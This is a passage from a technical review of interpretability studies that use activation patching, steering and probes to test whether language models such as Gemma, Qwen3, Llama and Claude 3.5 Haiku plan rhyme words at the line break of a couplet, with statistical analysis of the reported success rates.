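Replacing a with a′ changes the score by (α + γb)(a′ − a). If the rest of the model had been in state b′, the same replacement would have changed it by (α + γb′)(a′ − a). The two results differ by

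γ(b − b′)(a′ − a)

This difference is an interaction that disappears if γ is zero and grows with the distance between the old activation and the new one. A patch therefore measures the line break's contribution together with how that contribution depends on everything else. Minimal pairs help here too, because they keep a′ close to a.

Whole-state patches rarely seem to work by driving neurons to extreme values. In the unmodified models that Liu and Chen tested, 0.0% of successful patches relied strongly on neurons outside their natural range. But their test doesn't detect unnatural combinations of ordinary values, which a patch at a line break would produce.

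*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that a successful patch, like a successful injection, shows that a change is sufficient to produce an effect, but not that the patched part is necessary for it.

### Readable at the line break but ignored

Ma and Rui used probes and patches on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. To train the probes, they had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each tested model write its own. A linear probe then predicted the last word of the second line from the activation at a single token and layer. They trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200.

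The rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting that far ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, but in couplets the probes at the line break did far better. In the largest models, they were also more accurate than the probes on the tokens just after the line break, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between the line break and the token after it grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly different from zero, but it was clearly positive in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

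On this evidence, the three largest models might all plan at the line break. To test whether they use the information the probes found there, Ma and Rui patched activations between the first lines of five minimal pairs, which ended in "doom" or "dread", "bliss" or "joy", "dark" or "night", "grief" or "pain", and "fright" or "fear". They sampled 20 second lines per pair and counted how many rhymed with the donor line. When they replaced the state of "bliss" with that of "joy", for example, one model continued "until they all became a toy".

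For eight of the 14 models, the table gives the percentage of lines that took the donor's rhyme when one token was patched at every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
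| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, it did so at most 7% of the time, which Ma and Rui treat as noise. This null result is weak evidence about the smallest Qwen3 models, because patching the rhyme word itself hardly redirected them either, but it is much stronger evidence about Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the rhyme word worked about three times in four.

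Those two models are the clearest case of information that is present but not used. A probe can read the upcoming rhyme from their activations at the line break, but replacing those activations with ones from a poem with another rhyme did not change the ending. Steering with average differences had also failed at this position, possibly because the injection was too weak. Patching rules out that explanation because it inserts the whole state that the model computes when the line does end on the other word.

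Ma and Rui's patches don't show that the information at the line break has no function. The patches left the original rhyme word in place, so the model could ignore the line break and use the rhyme word just before it. The same model might rely on the line break if it couldn't attend to the rhyme word. The patches therefore show only which source these models use when the two conflict.

### The exception

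When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, patches at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the donor's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching those heads together along the route from the last word to the line break recovered about 90% of the peak effect.

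The crossover occurs because attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break partway through the layers. A patch at one layer changes only what later layers read from that token. Patching the last word therefore works only before the heads have copied from it. Patching the line break works only after the copying is finished, because the heads would otherwise overwrite the patch with the original rhyme.

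Some of the rival explanations don't fit this result. The prompts that Ma and Rui list already contain the opening words of the second line, such as "until they all", so the patched line break lies several tokens before the first word the model chooses. An effect limited to the next token can't explain the change of rhyme, because the prompt fixes that token. The words in each pair are also close in meaning, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain it. A generic disturbance would not favour the donor's rhyme either. Ma and Rui tested this at the last word by inserting a vector of zeros or the state from a sentence about the weather, and both produced the target rhyme at near-zero rates.

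The model could still be improvising from a stored copy of the rhyme sound, as it could with steering at the line break, because the five heads may copy only the sound. Ma and Rui counted any word from the donor's rhyme family as a success, so their success rates can't distinguish a plan to write "toy" from stored information that the line must rhyme with "joy". Patching between first lines with the same rhyme sound but different likely endings could distinguish them. Maar and colleagues tried to make the same distinction by steering between "night" and "light".

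It is also unclear how much the model depends on the line break when no one intervenes. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from there during ordinary writing or responds only when someone overwrites it. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the line break, their model still rhymed well. In ordinary text, the last word and the line break carry the same rhyme, and the model can take it from either. A patch makes them carry different rhymes, and the model then follows the line break about two times in three.

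The 63% is also an average over only five pairs, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. When Ma and Rui instead steered at the line break, adding 1.5 times the average activation difference between rhyme families, 85% to 95% of lines took the new rhyme across layers 30 to 40. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect a larger effect if the multiplier pushed the model further than a natural swap does.

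### A minimal pair in a small model

Jacopin turned to patching because his search for transcoder features might have missed the ones that represent a plan. Patching the whole state at a token copies every feature there, including any that a transcoder can't find.

He used four-line poems in which the third line opens a new couplet, so the fourth line has to rhyme with it. The donor and recipient poems differed only in the last word of the third line. He replaced the recipient's activations at the line break after that word with the donor's, then let the model write the fourth line. Seven pairings, three random seeds and 60 lines per run gave 1,260 lines in each condition. The results below come from patching every layer at once.

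| Lines out of 1,260 | No patch | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| End on the donor's rhyme | 4 | 11 |
| End on the recipient's own rhyme | 357 | 384 |
| Open with the last word of the donor's third line | 4 | 33 |

The rise from 4 to 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Patching one layer at a time gave at most 10 lines. If the model had followed the patched line break as reliably as it follows its own rhyme, about 350 lines would have changed. The patch didn't disrupt the recipient's own rhyme either.

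Jacopin calculates that the design could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4%, or about 18 lines. That is probably optimistic, because the calculation treats the lines as independent, though they come from only seven pairings. The design could have missed a small effect limited to certain poems, but not one as large as the effect in Gemma-3-27B.

His controls address two possible flaws that would have hidden any effect: patching code that did not work, and donor and recipient states that did not differ. The third row of the table is evidence that the code worked, since the donor's word opened the new line eight times as often after the patch. The donor and recipient states at the line break also differed measurably, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, where 1 means they point the same way. The line break in Gemma 2 2B therefore does encode which word came before it, although that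 information only occasionally affects the next word and hardly affects the rhyme.

Three controls tested whether the procedure changed rhymes for reasons unrelated to the swap. Patching a prompt with its own activations left the output unchanged in all 42 runs, and no probability moved by more than about one in a hundred million. Patching a token in the middle of a line, where the two poems are still identical, also changed nothing. An earlier version of the code failed this second check, which exposed a bug. In the third control, the donor's line ended on a different word that rhymed with the recipient's. The recipient's rhyme appeared in 114 of 420 lines instead of 136, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11).

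The test covers only Gemma 2 2B, which rhymed in 20% to 42% of lines on poems of this form. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8%, too few for a change of rhyme to show. Even so, the result means that Jacopin's earlier interventions in Gemma can't have failed merely because his search overlooked the features that hold the plan at the line break, unless the model stores the plan in a form that loses its effect when it conflicts with the preceding rhyme word.

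Unlike Ma and Rui's prompts, Jacopin's end at the line break, so patching there can also change the first word the model writes. A different first word can then change the rest of the line. His patch therefore has more ways to alter the text, but it changed the first word only slightly and had no detectable effect on the ending.

### Following an injection through two attention heads

Patching can also show how an injection reaches the output. Maar and colleagues used it this way in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, where steering at the line break works. They added a steering vector there at layer 27 and recorded how the model's internal components responded. They then ran the model without the vector, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with the same heads' outputs from the steered run. They did this only at the last token before the model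 chose its next word.

Maar and colleagues examined four couplets at points around the middle of the second line, where the steered and unsteered models had begun to favour different continuations. For instance, in a couplet whose first line ends in "brick", the second line starts "And stood for years, enduring". The unsteered model prefers to continue with "every trick", while the model steered toward "-ain" prefers "sun and rain". The researchers measured the score of the steered continuation's first word minus the score of the unsteered continuation's first word, so a positive difference means the model favours the steered continuation.

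| First line ends in | Steered continuation | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "pain" | "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "wing" | "bathed in golden light" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "height" | "the ages they sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

The share recovered is the change under patching divided by the change under steering. For "brick" it is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. In the last couplet, patching the two heads recovered two thirds of the effect, but the model still preferred its original continuation. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the heads' output into predictions of particular words, and patching those MLPs recovered nearly the whole effect.

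This result is more informative than the steered text. The words before the measured point were the same in every condition, so they can't have carried the effect. It must have travelled from the line break to a later token through attention, and most of it passed through two of the model's hundreds of attention heads.

The heads also make a hidden pathway less likely. They attend to the first line's last word and the line break, as we would expect of heads that fetch a rhyme. They contributed little when Maar and colleagues steered the model's answers to questions, where a different head in layer 39 mattered more. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary push on the output to pass through components so well suited to rhyming.

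But the head outputs that they inserted came from a steered run, so the experiment shows how the injected vector works, not what the heads do in an ordinary run. To test that, the researchers could patch the same two heads with their outputs from an unsteered couplet that rhymes differently, or remove the heads from an ordinary run to see whether the model stops rhyming. They also used only four couplets and looked at points where steering had already made a large difference. They acknowledge that they don't know whether other models carry the rhyme through so few heads.

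### Why the line break matters in some models

Patching confirms what steering suggested about most open models. Swapping activations at the first line's last word usually changes the rhyme, and swapping them at the line break doesn't. The simplest explanation is still that these models look back to the rhyme word when they need it.

Model size alone doesn't explain the two exceptions, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but it may matter within a family. Jacopin found no effect in Gemma 2 2B, and Ma and Rui's patches had no effect in the three smaller Gemma 3 models.

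The model family seems to matter more, but it isn't clear which property of the Gemma models is responsible. One candidate is tokenization. Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge a comma and the following line break into one token, whereas Gemma-3 keeps them separate. A line break with its own token might be a more convenient place to store a rhyme. But the smaller Gemma-3 models tokenize text the same way and don't use the line break, so tokenization could be at most part of the explanation.

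Instruction tuning is a less likely explanation. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked in both the base and the tuned versions of the two exceptions, so the cause probably predates the tuning. That leaves the architecture and the original training, and Ma and Rui list the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models as an open question.

The evidence for Gemma2 9B is also weaker than for Gemma-3-27B, because its line-break result rests on steering and on head outputs taken from steered runs. Ma and Rui didn't include Gemma2 9B in their patching experiments. Maar and colleagues suggest that steering works less well at the line break than at the last word because some of the rhyme information goes directly from the unaltered last word to later tokens. If so, swapping in natural activations at the line break in Gemma2 9B should change the rhyme in some lines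 but not others, as it did in Gemma-3-27B.

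## What a success rate shows

Claude 3.5 Haiku is not an open model, so nobody outside Anthropic can swap its activations between poems. The main evidence that its behaviour in the carrot couplet extends to other verse is a test that Lindsey and colleagues describe in one sentence. They injected the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases.

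For the carrot couplet, the researchers sampled 500 lines per intervention, enough to estimate a rate to within about four percentage points, but only for that couplet. The test on 25 poems makes up for this with a wider range, though with far fewer samples.

### The count behind the percentage

Seventy percent of 25 is 17.5, so the figure can't be an exact count of poems. The researchers most likely injected each word into each poem, for 50 cases, of which 35 succeeded, but the paper doesn't say this. The figure could also be 17 or 18 out of 25, rounded to 70%, or a share of many lines sampled from each poem. The calculations below assume 35 of 50.

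A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 35 of 50 this gives 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%.

The formula treats the 50 cases as independent, but each poem supplies two. If the intervention fails for "rabbit" in a poem, it may also fail for "green", perhaps because the poem's first line strongly suggests one ending. If ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes within a poem, the 50 cases are equivalent to about 50 / (1 + ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 that is 33 cases, and the interval widens to 53–83%. At ρ = 1 it is 25 cases, with an interval of 50–84%.

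None of these intervals accounts for the choice of words. The test used two words, and the same total could come from "green" succeeding in all 25 poems and "rabbit" in only 10. A third word might have a higher or lower success rate than either.

### What the 70% has to be compared with

Lindsey and colleagues give no baseline for this test and, as with the carrot couplet, no injection strengths. The sample lines they print are all successes.

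The simplest baseline is how often the model ends these lines on "rabbit" or "green" without intervention. That rate is probably close to zero, since neither word rhymes with any of the first lines in the published samples. If neither word had appeared in fifty lines generated without intervention, that would have put the baseline below about 7%. Injecting an unrelated feature, or a random direction of the same length, at the line break would give a more informative baseline. Injecting the same two features at another token would also help, because the position sweep covered only the carrot couplet.

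Ma and Rui report that patches at the last word of the first line reached peak success rates of 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B, based on 100 lines per layer for the pair "fright" and "fear". Their two control patches stayed near zero, and the upper end of the 95% interval was at most 17% at every layer. Maar and colleagues generated 1,000 unsteered couplets for each rhyme family, 50 from each of 20 first lines, and 1,000 steered couplets for each pair of families. Because the 1,000 couplets come from only 20 first lines, they amount to fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

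The missing strengths matter because they would show how the researchers arrived at the rate. If the researchers tuned the strength on the same 25 poems, 70% is a best case. If they chose it using the carrot couplet and then kept it fixed, the test is fairer, and some of the failures may have occurred because that strength didn't suit the other poems.

The scoring rule is also unclear. One of the lines printed as a success for "rabbit" ends with "hare". Either the researchers counted near misses, in which case the rate for the exact word is below 70%, or they included that line as an illustration without counting it.

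### Features in half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems, and the 70% success rate also has to be interpreted with that in mind. Either their transcoder missed the features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

The two explanations are easy to combine. Suppose that the model plans in a share q of poems, and that the transcoder captures the planned word in a share r of those. Then, if the features never appear without a plan,

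q × r ≈ 0.5

Finding planned words in half of the poems doesn't establish how often the model plans. If the transcoder captures every planned word, the model plans in half of the poems. If it captures 70% of them, the model plans in about 71% of the poems, and if it captures half, the model plans in all of them.

There is evidence that transcoder features cover the model's computation incompletely. In an overview of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that when models predict a word that rhymes with "bent", features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" contribute alongside features for "-ent" itself. They don't know whether the model combines these rough cues or the transcoder has split one representation into pieces. They also report that in many cases transcoders leave so much of the computation unexplained that important circuits can't be traced. Hanna and Ameisen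 found the sound "-ayed" split between features for the vowel and features for the final consonant, and their automatic search for rhyme features missed a fair number of them.

Other results suggest that models plan only some of the time. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a single program. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features in Qwen-3 that promote a specific rhyme word before the model writes it, and found them in only a small minority of couplets. They think a model learns to plan where planning is common and important enough in its training, which would leave it with separate planning abilities for separate tasks.

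The injection test adds a third possibility, induced planning in poems where Claude 3.5 Haiku had no plan of its own.

It is tempting to subtract the two figures and conclude that the injection induced planning in 20% of cases, but the subtraction fails for three reasons. The paper doesn't say that the 25 poems were the ones in which the team had looked for planned-word features. The figures also measure different things, since one is a share of poems in which a feature was already active and the other a share of injections that changed an ending. And even if both came from the same poems, the overlap would be unknown:

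| How the successes might be distributed | Success rate in poems with planned-word features | Success rate in poems without them |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated where the features were found | 100% | 40% |
| Spread evenly | 70% | 70% |
| Concentrated where no features were found | 40% | 100% |

All three rows give 70% overall, and the poems without known features contribute between 20 and 50 percentage points of that. The first row would suggest that injection works best where the model already has a plan to replace, and the last that an existing plan resists replacement. In all three rows, a success in a poem without known features could come from induced planning or from replacing a plan that the transcoder missed. A published breakdown of successes by poem would show which row is right, but not which of these two explanations is correct.

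### Why an injection can fail

On the same assumption, 15 of the 50 injections failed. A failure could mean that the model doesn't plan, but at least four other possible causes are compatible with planning.

The researcher may have injected the wrong feature. A word may have several features, only some of which act at the line break, and in Jacopin's small models the choice of feature made a large difference.

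The steering may have been too weak. Hanna and Ameisen chose their strengths for rhyme steering by manual search, and settled on multiplying the old rhyme's features by −3 and the new rhyme's by 7. They also report that injecting planned words into prose is sensitive to strength. A single strength for 25 poems would be too weak in some of them.

In the carrot couplet, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" when they injected "green", but their description of the 25-poem test mentions only injection. If they left the model's own planned word active in that test, the injected word had to compete with it.

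The model may also have found its rhyme by looking back at the last word of the first line, which Maar and colleagues suspect weakened line-break steering in the Gemma models. In the printed samples, "rabbit" and "green" didn't rhyme with the first lines, so the injected word also had to override the model's tendency to rhyme.

These causes would leave different traces in the failed lines:

| Cause | Likely failed line | Change that should make the injection work |
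|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | Much like the undisturbed line | Another feature for the same word |
| Weak dose | Much like the undisturbed line | A stronger injection |
| Competing target | Ends on the word the model had planned | Suppressing that word's features as well |
| Another route to the rhyme word | Leads up to the injected word but ends on a rhyme for the first line | Blocking attention to the first line's last word |

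Nobody has published the failed lines or tried these changes on the failed poems.

We would therefore expect a success rate below 100% even from a model that plans every line. If each of the four conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the injection would work in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of them. But allowing for misfires also makes successes less informative, because someone who explains a 70% success rate as planning with some misfires could explain 50% or 90% equally well by assuming a different misfire rate.

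### How far 35 of 50 favours planning

A likelihood ratio makes this more precise. It divides the probability of the result under one account by its probability under another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that planning predicts a success rate of 70% and a rival account predicts 60%. For 35 successes and 15 failures, the ratio is

(0.7 / 0.6)³⁵ × (0.3 / 0.4)¹⁵ ≈ 220 × 0.0134 ≈ 2.9

The result favours planning by about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely would now put the probability of planning at about 75%. If the two injections in each poem always succeeded or failed together, the ratio would fall to 1.7 to 1. A test would need about 140 independent cases, on average, to reach 20 to 1.

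The ratio depends heavily on what the rival predicts:

| Success rate predicted by the rival | Ratio in favour of an account that predicts 70% |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 10³² to 1 |
| 40% | about 10,000 to 1 |
| 50% | about 61 to 1 |
| 60% | about 3 to 1 |
| 70% | 1 to 1 |
| 80% | about 4 to 1 |

The first row represents no effect, with a generous allowance for lines that would have ended on "rabbit" or "green" anyway. The results from the 25 poems clearly rule out that explanation, and they would still do so after any plausible correction for correlated cases.

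The comparison is also biased towards planning, because it assumes that planning predicts 70%, the rate that best fits the result. If planning had predicted 80%, the same 35 successes would have slightly favoured the rival account that predicted 60%. None of the accounts actually predicts a particular rate, so the predicted rates have to come from measurements in other models.

Jacopin's steering of Gemma 2 2B gives a rough measurement of next-token bias. When the model was steered toward "around" at a line break, only 15 of 720 lines (about 2%) ended on that word. The models, features and prompts differ, but 2% is so far below 70% that next-token bias is not a serious explanation of the Haiku result. Topic bias is harder to rule out from the numbers alone, because nobody has measured how often a general push toward rabbits makes a line end on "rabbit". If the push were spread evenly over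 a seven-word line, the word would come last about one time in seven. Nouns come last more often than that, but 70% would still be high.

This test cannot distinguish planning from induced planning, because both work through the same machinery and so predict the same success rate, whatever that is. Testing more poems would narrow the interval around 70%, but the likelihood ratio between the two would stay at 1.

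### When the injected word scores as its own success

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In his whole-line experiment, Jacopin decided beforehand to count a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected word's rhyme group. By this rule, steering Gemma 2 2B toward "around" raised the number of redirected lines from 21 to 38 out of 720, which taken alone looks like a small effect on the rhyme.

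But a line that opens with "around" and closes with "around" counts as a success under this rule, although the second "around" may only repeat the first. He therefore recounted the lines under five stricter rules. Four of the six sets of counts are these:

| Endings that count | No intervention | Suppression and injection | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the rhyme group of "around" | 21 | 38 | 0.03 |
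| The same, except "around" itself | 17 | 23 | 0.42 |
| Any word in the group, if "around" doesn't occur earlier in the line | 20 | 4 | 0.0014 |
| Any word in the group, if "around" occurs nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 | 0.000014 |

Excluding lines that already contained the injected word turned the rise in successes into a fall from 20 to 4. The other two rules, which also exclude short and repetitive lines, left no successes under steering. Jacopin calls the recount exploratory because he chose the stricter rules after seeing the data.

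The fall to zero under steering is unremarkable. All but 17 of the 720 steered lines opened with "around", so only those 17 could satisfy the last rule, compared with 715 without an intervention. The group's rhymes appeared 17 times in those 715 lines, a rate of 2.4%, and at that rate 17 lines would contain none about two times in three. The p-values are small because the calculation treats every excluded line as a failure. The four lines that survive the third rule are odd. They open with "around", but it doesn't occur before their last word, so each apparently consists of that single word.

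The recount doesn't show that steering made the model less able to reach that rhyme. The second of the four rules is the fairest because it doesn't discard lines for how the intervention changed their openings. Under that rule, the count rises from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The apparent redirection came mostly from counting the injected word itself as a success.

Jacopin recommends a recount of this kind for any steering study in which the injected word can satisfy the success rule by itself. The 25-poem test is such a study, since a line succeeded if it ended on the injected word. A useful recount would record where "rabbit" and "green" appear in all the lines, including the failed ones. If the failed lines often contained the word near the beginning, the injection would look more like a general bias toward the word. If the word appeared only at the end or not at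 all, the injection would look more like a target for the end of the line.

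## Whether the rewritten line prepares for the injected word

A success rate such as the 70% for the 25 poems counts only last words. The earlier words in the line are evidence about the backward condition for planning, because a plan should make the model write a line that leads up to its ending. The model may have planned the new ending if it rewrites the line to lead up to it better, but if it keeps the old line and swaps the last word, the injection has only biased its output at the end.

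### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote its lines

Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph for the carrot couplet, working back from "like" in the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", instead of from "rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break also appeared in this graph. They fed into a group of comparison features, which are active just before phrases such as "like a", and those features made "like" more probable. According to the graph, the ending helped to select a word three words before it.

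Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to replace its comparison with a transition that suits "habit". Maar and colleagues, describing the experiment, quote the altered line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

The graph for "like" describes a run without intervention, so it is evidence about what the model does unaided, though only through the stand-in network. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "like" less likely, which supports the graph. The suppression is weaker evidence that a plan for "habit" produced "a powerful". The "habit" features may have become dominant and led the model to write a new phrase. Or the model, with less reason to write a comparison, may have written the next most likely phrase, "a powerful", and only then used "grab it" to choose a noun that fits and rhymes. Suppressing both candidates without injecting anything would help to separate these accounts.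 If the model still wrote "a powerful", the phrase didn't depend on "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then repeated their interventions at the line break and let the model write the whole second line again, with 500 samples per experiment. They report that the model altered the structure of its line to reach an ending that matched the intervention. They also print lines from four of the 25 poems:

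| First line ends in | Unaided second line ends in | Line after injecting "rabbit" | Line after injecting "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "light" | "night" | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
| "fall" | "all" | Soft and slow like a timid hare | And all the world is wet and green |
| "delight" | "might" | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green |
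| "Claude" | "flawed" | Who loved to chat like a rabbit | Who tried to be helpful and green |

Three of the four "rabbit" lines use "like a", as the carrot couplet did. That agrees with the graph in which "rabbit" features feed comparison features, and a comparison is an easy way to get an animal into a line about books or chatting. Three of the four "green" lines end with an adjective followed by "and green", a pattern that almost any adjective could fill.

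Topic bias explains "Upon the meadow's verdant green" as well as preparation does, even though the line looks like the best case of preparation because "meadow" and "verdant" both lead to "green". A push toward everything green would make all three words likelier, and "verdant" would be likely to appear near the others whether or not the model had planned the last word. The same is true of "hop and bounce" before "rabbit".

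In the line about the bot, by contrast, the words before "green" are "Who tried to be helpful and", which have nothing to do with plants or colours. A general push toward green things is therefore a poor explanation of the line. But those words hardly prepare for "green" either. An adjective can follow them, but "kind" would have suited them much better.

The line that ends on "hare" is hard to score. A plan for the word "rabbit" should have produced that word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition also covers plans for a concept, and "hare" would satisfy a plan for a small animal with long ears. But if plans for a concept count, a related word at the end of the line is no longer evidence against topic bias.

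All four of the model's unaided lines rhyme with the first line, and none of the eight steered lines does. A model choosing a couplet's ending would not choose "green" to follow "light". The researchers chose the target, and the model carried it out, losing the rhyme it would otherwise have kept. Choosing a target and executing it are separate abilities, and the steered lines are evidence only of execution. The evidence that the model can choose a target comes from the carrot couplet, where rhyme features fed "rabbit" and "habit" in the unaided run, and the line still rhymed with "grab it" after the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

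### A test of preparation

Any disturbance can change the words in the middle of a line. The new words prepare for the injected word only if they make it more likely than the old words did. We can measure this by giving the model both versions of the line with no intervention active and comparing how likely it makes the injected word.

Let x be the first line, w the words that the unaided model wrote before its last word, w′ the words it wrote there under the intervention, and t the target. Then

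preparation ratio = P(t | x, w′) / P(t | x, w)

Both probabilities come from the model without the intervention. A ratio well above 1 means the rewritten words lead to the target by themselves. A ratio near 1 means the words changed without preparing for the target, so the intervention must have supplied the ending directly.

Two of the published "green" lines show how the test would work. The probabilities are invented.

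| Unaided words | Rewritten words | P("green") after unaided words | P("green") after rewritten words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminating the peaceful | Upon the meadow's verdant | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Whose responses were never | Who tried to be helpful and | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

With these numbers, the moonlit line passes the test and the line about the bot fails it, although both end on "green".

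Passing this test doesn't establish that the model planned one particular word. "Upon the meadow's verdant" might raise the probability of "grass" as much as that of "green". The line would then prepare for the topic of meadows, and topic bias would still be a good explanation. Over many poems, the ratio for "green" should therefore exceed the ratio for words of similar meaning. It should also exceed the ratio for lines that the model writes after an injection in a random direction.

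The intervention has to be off because otherwise it can hide the effect of the words. Suppose that an injection adds a fixed amount to the target's log-odds, whichever words come before it. The figures for the moonlit line then change as follows:

| Added to the log-odds | P("green") after unaided words | P("green") after rewritten words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | 99% |
| 9 | 98.8% | 99.95% |

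The rewritten words add 3.2 to the log-odds in all three rows. But under the strongest injection, the model would almost always write "green" after either version, so someone who counted endings would see no difference.

The first line can also affect the result. In these poems it calls for a rhyme with "light", which makes "green" less likely in both versions. When the target rhymes with the first line, the model can predict it from that line without using the words in between. Deleting the first line shows how much the rewritten words contribute on their own.

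This test applies only when the injected word comes late in the line. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the line break, the injected word nearly always opened the line, so no earlier words in the line could have prepared for it.

### Regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues came close to this test in their study of 23 open models. Maar and Paperno had proposed the project on the funding site Manifund because they thought Anthropic had offered evidence from only one prompt, and they wanted quantitative evidence.

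They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. For example, from a couplet about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the line was written to end on a rhyme for "brick", the model should choose "trick" or another such rhyme more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. No steering is active in this test, because the steering acts on a token in the deleted first line.

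The chance baseline was how often the regenerated words fell into rhyme families that the line was not written for. In all 23 models, the rate for the right family was above this baseline. These lines were unsteered, so the result is evidence about what the models write unaided.

They then did the same with lines that a model had written while steered toward another rhyme family. These lines produced the target family about as often as unsteered lines produced their own. In Gemma3 27B, which rhymes well, the two rates were also close for individual rhyme families. The steering had therefore changed the words before the ending as well as the ending, and those earlier words led to the new rhyme.

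This in effect tests whether a line prepares for a whole rhyme family, with the first line deleted. If a model's steered rate matches an unsteered rate that is well above chance, the steered words must favour the target family more than unrelated lines do. Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from this.

Much of the effect could come from the last word or two before the gap. In "Soaring above bathed in a golden", most of the hint toward "light" comes from "golden". A model that chose "light" only when it reached "bathed" or "golden" would get the same score as one that chose it at the start of the line.

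Topic can also produce the effect. Many words in "-ight" are about light and darkness, and first lines that end in them probably are too. The model's second line would tend to stay on that topic, so the model would fill the gap with "light" or "night" even if it had never planned a rhyme. For steered lines, the first line belongs to another rhyme family, so its topic can't produce the effect. However, the steering vector is an average over lines that end in words such as "night" and "bright", so it may carry their topic as well as their sound.

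Finally, an average rate can hide differences between individual lines. In one set of couplets that Maar and colleagues print, they steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B from "-ick" to "-ore" at the line break by a different method, using the weights of a classifier trained to tell rhyme families apart. One unsteered line was "And stood for years, a testament to stick", and one steered line was "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The words before the ending are identical, so in this pair the steering replaced the rhyme word without preparing for it. Neither ending makes much sense, as we would expect if the model chose the rhyme at the last moment.

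In another set, they steered from "-eep" to "-ight" with two sparse-autoencoder features, and 832 of 1,000 lines used the new rhyme. After a first line about strong hearts that "softly weep", the unsteered model wrote lines such as "For a love that's lost, a secret they keep". The steered model wrote "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night". "Darkest" leads up to "night", and the whole line is good verse. So the same model produced both a line that looks prepared and one that looks improvised.

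Maar and colleagues also measured how much steering changed the model's predictions in the middle of the line. They fed the unsteered couplet to the model with and without steering and compared the probabilities for each next token. They counted the tokens at which the most likely continuation changed, and those at which the two distributions differed by more than a fixed amount. In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely continuation right after the line's first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". Steering can therefore affect a line from its start, but neither count measures whether the new words suit the new rhyme, which can only be measured by regenerating the line.

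### Steering couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested preparation as they had defined it, by checking whether the new words make the new rhyme fit. They steered five Qwen-3 models on the last word of a couplet's first line, multiplying the features for the old rhyme sound by −3 and the features for another couplet's sound by 7. Qwen-3 14B then ended its line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Counting shared vowels as rhymes, as in "craze" and "page", raises these figures to about 60% and 80%. The models therefore plan forward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because steering a representation several words earlier changed the ending.

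Steering also changed the words before the injected word. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before they diverged. For comparison, they had the model rewrite the line without steering, sampling each token according to its probability. In the two smallest models, steering changed the line no more than sampling did. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than the unsteered samples did, even when the model always chose its most likely token.

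To find out whether the changed words were a better preparation, they removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line and had the model finish each. They did this for two rhymes and under different conditions:

| Rhyme they counted | Steering while the model finishes the line | After the original words | After the steered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rhyme | On | About the same | About the same |
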